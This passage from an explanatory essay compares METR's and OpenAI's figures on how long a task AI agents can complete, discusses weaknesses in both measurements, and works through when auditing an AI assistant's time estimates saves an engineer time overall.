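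On these figures, OpenAI's agents reach a 50% success rate on tasks of around two hours, rather than 27. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on a broken tool. Another part arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled people. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster.

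Naam also compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time and finds a larger gap. Lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. But the projections come from a general ability index rather than METR's tests of those models, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The direction of the gap is therefore more certain than its size.

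OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that each task's length is an estimate of human effort. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give to agents. That effect could be large. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs, raising the share of monitoring jobs from 10% to 40% would lift the overall rate from 30% to 47% with no change in the agents.

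It is also hard to decide what counts as success. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that the success charts in OpenAI's earlier September report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct.

Some work cannot be checked automatically. In METR's November tests, models designed new ways of evaluating AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To audit such work, a person has to judge every attempt, which may take hours per item.

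If an assistant were asked how long a job it can handle and answered 27 hours, it would be roughly right about METR's tasks and badly wrong about OpenAI's. If it answered two hours, the reverse would be true. The engineer's code doesn't closely resemble either set of tasks, so she would learn more by testing the assistant on 20 of her own old bugs than from any of these numbers.

### When checking takes longer than the estimate saved

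Suppose the engineer spends $A$ minutes on an audit and then relies on the assistant for $N$ estimates, while still sizing up a share $s$ of those jobs herself to make sure nothing has changed. She saves time only if

$$t_{\text{ask}} + \frac{A}{N} + s\,t_{\text{person}} < t_{\text{person}}$$

As before, she needs 20 minutes to estimate a job and the assistant needs ten seconds. If preparing and grading each old bug takes her ten minutes, a 20-bug audit takes 200 minutes. If she then rechecks one job in ten, she saves just under 18 minutes per estimate, so the audit saves her time overall from the twelfth estimate on. A 50-bug audit saves her time only from the twenty-ninth.

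New versions of a model can arrive within weeks, so an engineer who needs only a few estimates a month might never recover the time she spent on the first audit. The second audit takes much less time because she can reuse the restored bugs and their tests. If grading takes two minutes per bug, a 20-bug audit takes 40 minutes, which she recovers by the third estimate.

For a small job with reliable tests, an attempt that costs 54 cents is cheaper than 20 minutes of her time, even if it often fails. But if she has to read a finished repair line by line to find out whether it works, each failed attempt also uses up her time.

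An AI assistant's estimate helps least on a large job of a kind the user has never given it, such as merging two customer databases. The user has no log to correct the estimate with and no old examples to audit, so checking it means working out the answer herself. She would learn more by giving the assistant a copy of the databases and a small spending limit, and seeing how far it gets.
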